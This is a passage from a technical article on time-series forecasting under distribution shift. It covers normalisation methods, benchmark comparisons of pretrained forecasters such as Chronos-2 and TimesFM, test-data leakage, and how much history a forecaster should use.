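2. The standard deviation becomes a s(x), because adding b to every value doesn't change their spread.
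3. The normalised lookback is (ax + b − a m(x) − b)/(a s(x)) = (x − m(x))/s(x), the same as before, so g returns the same output.
4. The forecast is therefore f(ax + b) = a s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + a m(x) + b = a f(x) + b.

Mathematicians call this property affine equivariance. The proof uses only the first two facts about m and s, so it also works if, for example, the median replaces the mean. The property fails for negative a, because turning a lookback upside down changes the signs of the normalised values. The tiny constant makes the property slightly inexact when the standard deviation is very small.

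On a linear trend, each lookback is an earlier one plus a constant, so all lookbacks normalise to the same input. For any rising line, a lookback of four values becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the correct next value is always 2.24. The decision tree trained on the series from 1 to 100 repeated 100 forever when its inputs were not normalised. With normalisation, every training example has the same input and the same answer, so the tree returns 2.24 for the lookback 97, 98, 99, 100. Multiplying by the lookback's standard deviation and adding its mean gives a forecast of 98.5 + 1.118 × 2.236 = 101, and the tree continues correctly to 150 and beyond.

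Steady exponential growth works the same way, except that later windows are multiples of earlier ones. The lookbacks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 have the same normalised values, so a forecaster that learned to continue the first with 16 will continue the second with 16,384. Normalisation makes this possible, but the model must still learn the right continuation, and some pretrained forecasters underestimate exponential growth.

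With random noise added, the normalised window still has the same distribution at every date if the noise stays the same size around a linear trend, or grows in proportion to the level of an exponential one. The same is true of a random walk, because the distributions of its windows differ only in their starting level.

### What normalisation cannot fix

Normalisation keeps the shape of a lookback and its correlations. If φ changes from 0.9 to −0.9, a forecaster that learned to follow the last value will still do so after normalisation, and will still be wrong. *NoRIN* points out that subtracting one number and dividing by another can't reshape a distribution, so a skewed lookback stays skewed.

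A change in growth rate alters the shape of the normalised lookback only slightly, but can greatly change the correct forecast. Suppose a nearest-neighbour forecaster has learned only from series that double at each step, and receives 8, 12, 18, 27, which grows by half at each step. The normalised lookbacks are similar: the doubling series runs from −1.03 to 1.59, and the slower one from −1.15 to 1.50. But the correct normalised next value is 4.57 for the doubling series and 3.39 for the slower one. The forecaster returns 4.57, which is about 49 on the original scale, while the true next value is 40.5.

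Removing level and scale also can't correct for a break between the lookback and the horizon, because the mean and standard deviation come only from values before the break. Forecasts stay biased for some time afterwards. Suppose the mean of independent noise with variance 1 rises by 6, and the forecaster has learned to predict the mean of the last 96 values. When 24 of those values come from after the shift, the mean of all 96 is only about 1.5 above the old level, so the forecast is 4.5 too low on average. The bias doesn't disappear until all 96 values come from after the shift. A shorter lookback adapts faster, but its mean is a noisier estimate of the level.

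Sometimes the correct forecast depends on the level. Suppose a reservoir starts empty, fills by 5 units a day, and stops at its capacity of 100. An early lookback might be 10, 15, 20, 25, followed by 30. When the reservoir has just filled, the lookback is 85, 90, 95, 100, followed by 100 again. Both lookbacks normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, but the correct normalised forecast is 2.24 for the first and 1.34 for the second. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* illustrates the same problem with a signal that saturates.

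One filling of the reservoir gives 18 rising lookbacks of four values. The next value is 5 higher after 17 of them and unchanged after the last. A forecaster trained on normalised windows with squared error must make the same prediction for all 18, so it predicts the average rise, 4.72. When the reservoir is full at 100, it forecasts 104.72, which exceeds the capacity. A forecaster trained on the original values could learn that filling stops at 100, but it would be wrong if engineers raised the dam, so the level helps only while the capacity stays the same.

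When growth slows gradually towards a limit, as on an S-shaped curve, the shape of the lookback window gives some sign of the slowdown. But early windows look almost exactly exponential whatever the limit is. After normalisation, such a window doesn't show whether the series has reached 1% or 2% of its limit, and that difference affects long-horizon forecasts.

### Putting the lost information back

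Liu, Wu and colleagues called this loss of information "over-stationarization". They worked with transformers, networks that calculate how much weight each position in the lookback should give to every other position. These weights, called attention, come from scores. Each score is the product of a "query" vector for one position and a "key" vector for the other. Two lookbacks that differ only in level and scale have the same attention after normalisation.

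"Non-stationary Transformers" (Liu et al., 2022) derives what normalising the lookback removes from the attention scores, assuming that the layers before attention are linear. The original scores equal the normalised scores multiplied by the variance of the lookback, plus a shift for each key position and terms that are the same for all keys, which cancel when the softmax turns scores into weights. The model therefore multiplies the normalised scores by a number τ and adds a shift Δ for each key position. Small networks estimate τ from the original lookback and its standard deviation, and Δ from the original lookback and its mean. Across six datasets, normalisation and this correction together reduced the MSE of a standard Transformer by an average of 49%.

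*Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses differences in level and scale between the lookback and the horizon. RevIN restores the forecast with the lookback's statistics, which assumes that the horizon will have a similar level and spread. Dish-TS instead calculates one level and scale from the lookback to normalise the input, and a second level and scale, also from the lookback, to restore the output. Each level is a learned weighted sum of the lookback's values, and each scale measures how far those values lie from that level. During training, an extra penalty pushes the output level towards the true mean of the horizon. The reported reductions in error averaged 28.6% for single series and 21.9% for several series forecast together.

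Both methods lose exact affine equivariance. The weights in Dish-TS don't have to add up to 1, and if they add up to 0.9, raising every lookback value by 100 raises the restored level by only 90. Likewise, τ and Δ depend on the original mean and scale, so they can help forecast a reservoir near its capacity but may be inaccurate at levels that never occurred in training.

*Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAN, which normalises short slices of the lookback separately. For example, the lookback 18, 22, 28, 32 splits into two slices with means of 20 and 30 and standard deviations of 2, so the normalised input is −1, 1, −1, 1. A small separate network predicts the statistics of the next slice, perhaps a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2. If the main forecaster continues the pattern with −1, 1, the final forecast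 is 38, 42. Training fits the statistics network first, then keeps it fixed while fitting the main forecaster. SAN can follow a level that changes predictably, but it can't anticipate a sudden break after the lookback, because the lookback contains no sign of it.

NLinear, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is much simpler. It subtracts the last value in the lookback window from every value in the window, applies a linear forecaster and adds the last value back. NLinear was important mainly because it and a similar model, DLinear, showed that linear forecasters could match and sometimes beat complex transformers.

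Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that NLinear and RevIN both constrain a linear forecaster's weights to sum to 1 for each forecast step. The forecast shifts by the same amount as the level only if the weights meet this condition. Both methods allow any weights that do. They differ only in the added constant, which NLinear keeps fixed and RevIN multiplies by the lookback's standard deviation.

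This restriction adds little error when the lookback is long, even if the mean never shifts. In the earlier AR(1) with φ = 0.6, a lookback of one value allows only the last-value rule, which has a one-step MSE of 1.25, compared with 1 for the correct rule. With 96 values, the best weights that add up to 1 have an MSE of 1.01, because the forecaster can estimate the mean from the lookback and pull the forecast towards it.

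### Do the gains survive a linear baseline?

The large gains of 2022 and 2023 came mostly from adding normalisation to transformers that forecast poorly without it. The table shows the errors that Liu, Wu and colleagues reported for forecasts 96 steps ahead (24 weeks for influenza). The last column gives the errors that Liu, Cheng and colleagues reported for DLinear without instance normalisation.

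| Dataset | Transformer | Transformer, normalised | Normalised, with corrected attention | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.567 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.086 |
| Electricity use | 0.260 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.140 |
| Road traffic | 0.647 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.411 |
| Weather | 0.395 | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Influenza | 4.748 | 2.573 | 2.294 | 2.297 |

Normalisation alone accounts for most of the improvement on every dataset, and correcting the attention usually adds little at this horizon. The plain linear model matches or beats the corrected transformer. Its longer lookback may explain part of its advantage, since it used 336 past values where the transformer used 96 (96 and 36 for influenza).

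Toner and Darlow measured how normalisation affects linear regression. They calculated the weights with an exact formula, so differences in training couldn't affect the comparison. The four ETT datasets record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, hourly or every 15 minutes.

| Dataset | 96 steps, without | 96 steps, with | 720 steps, without | 720 steps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
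| ETTh2 | 0.309 | 0.270 | 0.900 | 0.380 |
| Exchange rates | 0.091 | 0.086 | 1.392 | 0.992 |
| ETTm2 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.415 | 0.349 |
| ETTh1 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.491 | 0.460 |
| ETTm1 | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.413 | 0.415 |
| Road traffic | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.450 | 0.448 |
| Weather | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Electricity use | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.197 | 0.203 |

At 720 steps, normalisation cut the error by 58% on ETTh2 and 29% on exchange rates, but on the last four datasets it made almost no difference or slightly increased the error. Even the gain on exchange rates depends on the baseline. DLinear, which can represent exactly the same rules as ordinary linear regression but learned its weights iteratively, had an error of 0.929 without normalisation and 0.920 with it.

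SAN also helped DLinear, a linear forecaster, on some datasets. Averaged over four horizons, it reduced the error by 21% on ETTh2, 11% on influenza and 8% on exchange rates. The reduction was about 1 or 2% on electricity use, and on road traffic SAN slightly increased the error at every horizon.

Comparisons among the newer methods are less reliable. Fan, Wang and colleagues reported that Dish-TS beat RevIN by more than 10% on average. But when Liu, Cheng and colleagues compared the two on nine datasets and two transformers, Dish-TS had the higher error in 16 of 18 cases. One difference is that Fan, Wang and colleagues kept the data in its original units, without the usual rescaling by the training set's mean and standard deviation. Two of their three baseline models hardly learned from the electricity data in that form, which makes the gains from adding Dish-TS look larger.

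SAN did best in most of the 18 cases but did worse than RevIN on the weather dataset with both transformers. Later papers report further improvements on much the same datasets. *Frequency Adaptive Normalization for Non-Stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Ye et al., 2024) reports average MSE reductions of 8% to 38%, and *TimeAPN* (2026) reports lower errors than RevIN, Dish-TS and SAN. The reversal for Dish-TS is a reason to wait for independent tests before relying on such rankings.

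### When normalisation makes forecasts worse

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, found that RevIN could greatly increase a linear forecaster's error. On exchange rates, it raised DLinear's error at 720 steps from 0.346 to 0.842, whereas Toner and Darlow found almost no effect on DLinear. On ETTh2, it reduced the error at the same horizon from 0.340 to 0.222, in line with Toner and Darlow's results.

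The exchange-rate dataset is too small for a reliable test at a horizon of 720 days. It has 7,588 daily values, and researchers usually test on the last fifth. Those 1,518 days contain only two non-overlapping 720-day windows, so the result depends mainly on what a few currencies happened to do in two periods.

Fu and Yang found that RevIN raised DLinear's MSE on electricity use at 96 steps from 13.3 to 104.0. The mean absolute error only roughly doubled, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a small number of very large errors must account for most of the increase. They attribute these errors to extreme values in the lookback, which inflate its standard deviation. When they replaced the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a measure based on the median distance from the median, the MSE fell to 12.9.

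Flawed data may also have played a part. Fu and Yang checked for extreme values using the ratio of the standard deviation to the median distance, which averaged 522 million on this dataset. A ratio that large means the median distance is almost zero, as it is when more than half the values in a lookback are identical. They also could not compute skewness for the dataset, as happens when a lookback is constant. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* explains that some datasets record missing values as zeros, which creates long constant stretches with sudden ends that no model can predict. It reports that training became more stable after those windows were removed.

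Sometimes a spike marks the start of a turbulent period rather than an error, and then the larger standard deviation is a better guide to the future than the robust one. Fu and Yang tried to choose between the two automatically, using RevIN on datasets with frequent breaks and a robust version elsewhere. This did worse than using the simple robust method everywhere, which had the best average rank.

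*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* tests variations of RevIN with PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, on later dates from customers or sensors absent from training. The learned numbers α and β made no difference. Calculating the training loss before restoring the scale, so that large customers don't dominate it, reduced the error on electricity use from 0.93 to 0.59 for a lookback of 168 hours and a horizon of 24.

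With one mean and standard deviation for the whole training set, the error in the same electricity test was 23.55, about 40 times as high. Much of the advantage of normalising each lookback came from differences in size between customers. For customers in the training data, it reduced the error only about fourfold, from 20.56 to 4.91. The larger gain therefore reflects the use of one model for many series more than change over time within a series.

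On road traffic, normalising each lookback raised the error at every setting, for example from 6.99 to 8.26 with a lookback and horizon of 504 hours each. The sensors' levels were already similar and changed little between training and test. Normalisation made the training and test lookbacks less alike by the researchers' measures, and it removed the level, which the model might have used to forecast.

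The researchers also tested RevIN's assumption that the horizon's mean differs from the lookback's by a fixed multiple of the lookback's standard deviation. On artificial series built to satisfy this assumption, adding the right fixed correction reduced the error by 15%. On real datasets, the difference varied too much from window to window for the correction to work.

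## Pretrained forecasters under shift

Normalising each lookback window lets one model forecast series of very different scales. Pretrained forecasters such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM take this furthest by forecasting new series without further fitting, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

### Inferring the process from the lookback

A forecaster fitted to one series learns that series' rule, but one fitted to thousands of series with different rules does well only if it can infer from each lookback which rule applies. Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) relate this to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

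In the autoregression whose φ switched from 0.9 to −0.9, a rule fitted before the switch had an MSE of 3.43 afterwards. A forecaster that estimates φ from the lookback has an MSE of about 0.192 once all 96 values in the lookback come from after the switch, barely above the minimum of 0.19. Pretrained models seem to contain the information needed for this, since Choi and colleagues recovered φ quite accurately from Chronos-2's embeddings.

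Soon after the switch, however, the lookback contains values from both regimes. If only 24 of the 96 values are from the new regime and the forecaster weights them all equally, it estimates φ at about 0.45 and its MSE is 2.01, about twice that of always predicting zero. Training on many series with sudden switches could teach it to rely more on recent values, but the lookback cannot include a switch that happens after it ends.

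The case for pretraining therefore depends on stationarity across the whole collection of series rather than within each one. Individual series may drift or break, as long as similar drifts and breaks occurred in the training series. Kuznetsov and Mariet's bound still applies, so adding series doesn't help if they all later change in a new way.

### Benchmark results

GIFT-Eval is the public forecasting benchmark with the most entries. It contains 28 datasets with over 144,000 series from seven domains (Aksu et al., *GIFT-Eval*). fev-bench has 100 tasks, some with additional input series. On 24 November 2026, GIFT-Eval had 61 zero-shot entries and fev-bench had 39 (*Tafsut*, 2026).

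Both benchmarks score probabilistic forecasts. A common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Lower scores are better. According to *$t_0$* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 led the released zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval in September with a CRPS of 0.4557. The paper's own t0-beta model was third, 4.0% behind. It was also third on fev-bench and fifth on TIME, a benchmark built from datasets outside the public pretraining collections.

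*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares leading models with the seasonal last-value rule, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. For each model, the table gives the error on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks divided by the rule's error, in the model's best and worst of eight categories.

| Forecaster | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
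| Toto 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Timer-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Last value | 0.87 | 1.41 |

The pretrained models clearly beat both naive rules, but their order relative to one another is much less certain. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) estimates that two GIFT-Eval entries must be about 6.8 rank places apart for their difference to be distinguishable from noise, while the median gap between neighbours is 0.91. One reason is that the benchmark's 97 test configurations come from only 28 datasets, and results on configurations from the same dataset tend to be correlated. The paper also notes that no leaderboard records how much history each model receives. This matters under shift because a model can infer a regime only from its lookback.

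### Leaked test data

High scores on these benchmarks are evidence of generalisation only if the test data were not in the models' pretraining data. Public forecasting datasets are scarce, so the same ones often end up in both pretraining collections and tests. A network that has memorised a test series can then reproduce its future values, like the rule that reached zero training loss by memorising independent noise.

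Even a small leak of test data can change the ranking. If a model has memorised 1 task in 100 and otherwise performs as well as a rival, its average error is 1% lower. On GIFT-Eval, t0-beta led the largest Toto 2.0 model by only 0.45%.

Leaks are especially misleading in tests of distribution shift. A model trained on data up to 2019 has no example of the sudden fall in traffic during the 2020 lockdowns. If the training data include 2020 records from the same sensor or nearby ones, the test no longer measures how the model handles an unfamiliar break. Developers can also leak information without training on the test set, by using test scores to choose among versions of a model.

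Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that private test sets and date cut-offs help only for a while, because any publicly released benchmark can enter the next model's training data.

A live benchmark avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does this with activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It uses hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of four kinds of event, such as newly opened issues, for 400 popular projects. Releases, new tools and outside events make these series highly non-stationary.

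In the results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models ranked in the top four of eleven. Garza and colleagues divide each model's error by the error of a model that always forecasts zero. For point forecasts, the median ratio was 0.61 for TimesFM 2.5, between 0.76 and 0.79 for TiRex, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-2, and 1.27 for the seasonal last-value rule.

The probabilistic forecasts were less impressive. TimesFM 2.5 had the best median CRPS ratio, at 1.06, and the other three pretrained models had ratios of 2.15 to 2.34. Always forecasting zero would have scored better than each of them in more than half of the cases. These early results cover a short time, as the first hourly forecasts date from 8 February. They are good evidence that the models' success isn't only memorisation, but they can't show how the models handle a lasting shift.

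### Nine shifts in road traffic

Benchmark averages don't show which changes harm a forecaster. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on nine shifts in traffic data from 1,248 road sensors. The Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay Area sensors record speed every 5 minutes, and those in San Diego count vehicles every 15 minutes. Both models received the latest 512 values and forecast the next 12.

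In each dataset, the researchers compared errors on weekdays with those on weekends, errors in peak hours with those in off-peak hours, and errors for one group of sensors with those for a group elsewhere. They measured each shift by its Wasserstein-1 distance. For two equally large sets of readings, this is the average gap between values of the same rank after both sets are sorted. If every reading rises by 10, the distance is 10. The units differ between datasets, so the distances in the table are comparable only within a region.

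| Region | Shift | Distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
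| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Errors fell in seven of the nine cases. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in each region, yet both models did better during them. San Diego's weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset but the largest increase in Chronos-2's error. Resampling whole days gives a 95% interval of 13% to 45% for that increase. For TimesFM the interval is −2% to 20%, so its 8% rise could be due to chance.

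Across the nine shifts, the correlation between distance and harm was −0.47. With so few cases this doesn't establish a negative relationship (p = 0.20), but it doesn't support using the distance as a warning signal. Part of the reason is that normalisation makes the models affine equivariant, so a change of level doesn't affect their accuracy, even though it adds fully to the distance. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this equivariance by adding 1,000 to real data, which changed Chronos-2's error by only 0.78%, a change they attribute to rounding.

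Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because distances calculated on normalised windows predicted harm no better. All these distances also ignore the order of the values, so they would be zero for the reversal of φ, which made the error eighteen times as large.

Some of the changes in error reflect how hard each period is to forecast. When the researchers measured performance against a historical average (in traffic research, usually the average for the same time of the week), the Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure, because the average also did worse there. By this measure, the correlation with distance was close to zero. San Diego's weekends remained the worst case. Both the historical average and the networks trained on San Diego's traffic did better on those weekends than over the whole test period, so the weekends weren't hard to forecast in themselves.

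### Why San Diego's weekends went wrong

In the San Diego data, the 512-value lookback covers 128 hours, less than a week. At noon on a Saturday, it starts at 4 a.m. on Monday and contains no earlier weekend. At noon on a Sunday, it includes all of Saturday. The errors fit this pattern closely. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays, and TimesFM's rose by 34% on Saturdays and fell by 10% on Sundays.

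If this explanation is right, a two-week lookback should remove much of the problem, but Bishi and colleagues tried only shorter ones. With 48 hours, the weekend errors changed by about 3%, and with 24 hours they grew. The Los Angeles and Bay Area lookbacks were only about 43 hours, but weekend speeds there were easier to forecast for nearly every model, including the historical average.

The researchers then tried several repairs. Some used Graph WaveNet, a network trained on the traffic data that also learns how sensors affect each other. The table gives mean absolute errors for weekends in San Diego, in vehicles per 15 minutes.

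| Forecaster | Error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2, adapted during use | 27.80 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 23.82 |
| Historical average | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, all training data | 16.21 |
| Graph WaveNet, weekdays only | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet, small sample of all days | 15.35 |
| Graph WaveNet, equally small sample of weekdays | 29.27 |

The last two rows show the effect of the kind of training data separately from the effect of the amount. With the same number of training windows, the network's error was almost twice as high when those windows included no weekends. Training on weekends alone gave an error of 15.60, about the same as training on the mixed sample.

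For the adaptation test, the researchers added a small module to Chronos-2, prepared it on weekday data, and updated it on each new lookback. The module reduced the model's probabilistic loss by 13.1% on weekdays but increased it by 8.3% on weekends. Giving Graph WaveNet the same kind of normalisation as the pretrained models narrowed the gap between its weekday and weekend errors, but the weekend error was still 27.85.

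A simple method worked better than adaptation. Weekends are known in advance, so the researchers used validation data to choose a forecaster for each type of day: Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. This reduced the error over the whole test period from 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone to 20.46. Graph WaveNet was still better, at 18.50.

The result shows that pretrained models can miss a known cycle when neither the lookback nor any other input reveals it. Weekends are among the most predictable shifts, so the result doesn't show that these models fail on unforeseeable changes. The San Diego data appear in the public collection released with Moirai, so Moirai may have trained on them, which would make the failure more striking. The collections behind Chronos-2 and TimesFM aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether those models trained on the San Diego data.

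### The edge of a traffic jam

Averages can also hide failures that last minutes instead of days. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three older pretrained models, Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 1.1, on data from traffic sensors that often record congestion. They called a period free-flowing if all speeds were above 55 mph, congested if all were below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise.

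In the Bay Area, forecasts up to an hour ahead had an average error of about 3 mph overall and 11 mph in transitions. In transitions, Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals contained the true value only 54.9% of the time, and Moirai's contained it 71.6% of the time.

This happens because traffic on a road near its capacity has two likely futures. If it is equally likely to stay at 65 mph or drop to 15, every point forecast between those speeds has an expected absolute error of 25 mph. No model can avoid that error, but a good probabilistic forecast would give weight to both outcomes. The pretrained models' distributions instead peaked between them, at speeds that traffic rarely holds for long.

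This comparison has the same weakness as tests on record-breaking weather, because the researchers labelled each period after seeing its outcome. If traffic breaks down on 5% of mornings, a correct 90% interval can exclude breakdowns and so miss every morning when one occurs. Coverage below 90% in transitions therefore does not prove that a model's probabilities are wrong.

Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison, however, by drawing forecasts directly from what each sensor had recorded after similar speeds in the past. These distributions covered about 82% of the same transitions, though their point forecasts were much worse overall in Los Angeles, with an error of 12.9 mph compared with about 6 mph.

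Replacing some of Chronos-Bolt's samples with such historical draws raised its Bay Area coverage from 54.9% to 71.2%. A standard method that only widens the intervals after misses reached 56.1%. The combined forecasts had intervals roughly 50% to 80% wider. Both traffic regimes were common in the historical data, so the difficulty was representing uncertainty about the next switch, not handling an unfamiliar regime.

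### Simple patterns and fine-tuning

Artificial series make it easier to see what a model has failed to learn, because the right forecast is known. Ghoroghchian and colleagues built SimpleTimeBench from 28 artificial processes, with lookbacks of 208 values and horizons of 48. An unbiased forecast should fall between the historical mean and the true value about half the time. On trends and cycles, Chronos-2's forecasts fell there 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%.

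Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly. On exponential curves, 92% of its forecasts were too close to the mean, and its forecast steps were about half as large as the true ones. Its error was still only 37% of the last-value rule's.

A model trained on real data can reasonably forecast that exponential growth will slow. At 5% a step, a series grows tenfold in 48 steps, and few real series sustain that. But the same forecast is a mistake when the series follows an exact exponential curve with no sign of slowing.

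Chronos-2's architecture doesn't cause this particular error, since fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) can reduce it. After fine-tuning on exponential series, the model's percentage error and two measures of how well it matched the curve's movements each improved by more than 50%, so normalisation doesn't prevent it from learning exponential growth. But the fine-tuning made its forecasts of some other patterns worse.

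Fine-tuning on all 28 processes at once reduced percentage error by a median of only 4.6%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture can't represent all the patterns at once, but they say longer or different training might help. One unsuccessful round of fine-tuning is weak evidence that the architecture has a permanent limit.

The models also made little use of other series that could warn of a change. In one test, Chronos-2 received a second series that ran 48 steps ahead of a random walk, so its input already contained the answer to every forecast. The second series reduced its error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the last-value rule. Another test used two gauges on the Delaware River, where water takes about 14 hours to travel from one to the other. Adding the upstream gauge cut the error of the linear model DLinear by 24%, but that of Chronos-2 by only 6%.

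In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) tested whether models could continue a regular alternation of regimes. Their series rose or fell by 1 at each step and reversed direction at fixed intervals. Given 200 past values, Chronos-2 continued the pattern when the interval was 25 steps or less, but didn't when it was 50 or more. TimesFM 2.5 already struggled at 25, although the past values included seven reversals. At an interval of 100, they included only one, which isn't enough to establish a cycle.

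Both models' forecasts of AR(1) series have higher correlations between neighbouring values than the series themselves. Jander and colleagues also conclude from this that the models exaggerate persistence, but that doesn't follow, because even the best forecast is smoother than the series when the shocks can't be predicted. For φ = 0.3, the best forecasts of the next three values are 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 times the last value, which soon make a nearly flat line.

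### Faults in the input

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on deliberately damaged inputs from six standard datasets. It used four kinds of fault: a brief shock with distorted timing, a broken relationship between series, a false change of regime with missing values, and a sensor error that spreads to other series.

The first two kinds of fault raised the median error of every model by 18% or less. The false regimes and spreading errors were far more damaging. The table gives the MSE of selected forecasters, averaged over all four kinds of fault.

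| Forecaster | Undamaged input | Damaged input |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 165.6 |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 153.1 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 0.55 | 86.6 |
| DLinear | 0.56 | 66.9 |
| Last value | 1.24 | 129.5 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Models that did well on undamaged data tended to have larger relative increases in error on damaged data, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and robustness. The three pretrained models had the largest increases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models rely on strong assumptions learned in pretraining and can't recover when a fault violates those assumptions.

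A simpler explanation is the design of the test. The researchers changed only the lookback and scored every forecast against the original future. If they raised the end of the lookback by 10, the correct forecast would ignore the rise, even though it should follow the rise after a real mean shift. A model that responds fully to changes in level would therefore be off by 10.

Forecasters that hardly respond to unusual inputs therefore score better on the damaged-input test. The LSTM probably does so well because its units level off when inputs become extreme, which would hurt its forecasts if the series had really moved. The last-value rule also had an error above 100, even though it uses no pretraining.

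The false regimes resemble readings from a faulty sensor on a system that is working normally, rather than the events Zhao, Xu and Xue use to justify such tests, such as the 2021 Texas winter storm and the pandemic lockdowns. Electricity demand actually changed during both events, so a forecaster that ignored its recent inputs would have done badly. The benchmark identifies a real risk in feeding unchecked sensor data to a pretrained model, but it doesn't test natural distribution shift.

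### Is a universal forecaster a category error?

The same lookback can require opposite forecasts, depending on whether a sensor has failed or the system has changed. *Position* uses this kind of ambiguity to argue more generally that a universal forecaster rests on a category error, because it treats time series as one kind of thing when the series share only a format.

*Position* argues that pretraining works on images because they all follow certain rules, such as that a cat moved to the left is still a cat. It finds no such rule for time series. Doubling every return on a share leaves a plausible series of returns, but doubling the voltages in a heart recording may make a healthy patient look sick. The paper calls images and language "modalities" and time series a "container".

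A forecaster can work without a rule that holds for every series, though, by learning many partial regularities, such as trends, cycles and persistence, and using the lookback to decide which apply. *Position* itself accepts joint training on related fields such as traffic and electricity load. Jander and colleagues mention that a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series came close to the full model's accuracy. Those series don't come from any particular field, so general patterns must account for much of what transfers.

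*Position* also claims that, without shared rules, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the length of the window. For ε = 0.5 and d = 96, that is about 8 × 10²⁸ examples. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the function has no structure that a model can exploit. The dispute is over whether real series have such structure, and pretrained models' results on new series suggest that they do.

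The most persuasive premise in *Position* is that the same lookback can lead to different futures. Its example is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a share price with a steady drift or a machine approaching a target of 10. A universal model can't distinguish the two, so it averages their futures. The example doesn't quite work, because the machine's formula makes each step smaller than the last, so it can't produce these equal steps. A reservoir that fills steadily and then stops is a better example.

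Averaging the possible outcomes is still the right response to real ambiguity under squared error, and a probabilistic model can report both possibilities. A specialist model built for reservoir data will do better, but only because it has more information. A universal model could receive the same information as an extra input, but it would have to learn to use such inputs better than Chronos-2 does now.

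Finally, *Position* argues that no forecaster can predict the effects of an outside intervention from past values alone, however much data it trained on. This is true, but it applies equally to a specialist model trained on a single series, so it is an objection to relying on history alone, not to training on many fields.

*Position* attributes the models' high benchmark scores to memorisation and leaked test data. Leakage is a serious problem for static benchmarks, but it can't explain the results on Impermanent, because the outcomes didn't exist when the models made their forecasts. San Diego's weekends better support *Position*'s practical advice to train separate large models for related fields and give them information about outside events.

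The paper also proposes judging forecasters by time to recovery, the number of steps after a break until the error returns to its earlier average. Benchmark averages don't measure this, but the proposed formula stops at the first error that is small enough. In the earlier example, where the mean shifted by 5, the old AR(1) rule's one-step forecasts had a permanent bias of 2. With normal shocks of variance 1, each squared error still has a 16% chance of being no higher than the old average, so the rule would appear to recover after about six steps without having improved. Averaging the error over a longer period after the break would avoid most of these false recoveries.

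## Updating a forecaster as the series changes

A forecaster with frozen parameters can respond to a change only through its lookback window. If the new rule can't be inferred from that window, the forecaster has to learn it from data that arrive after deployment. The operator must then decide how quickly to reduce the influence of old data.

### How much history to use

Suppose a series is independent noise with variance σ² around a level that rises by d per step, and the forecast is the average of the last n values. The middle of those values lies about n/2 steps back, so the forecast is too low by about dn/2. Noise in the average adds a variance of σ²/n. The estimate of the level therefore has a squared error of about

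d²n²/4 + σ²/n.

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, d²n/2 − σ²/n², is zero, which gives n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3). With σ² = 1 and d = 0.01, the best n is about 27.

| Values averaged | Error from drift | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
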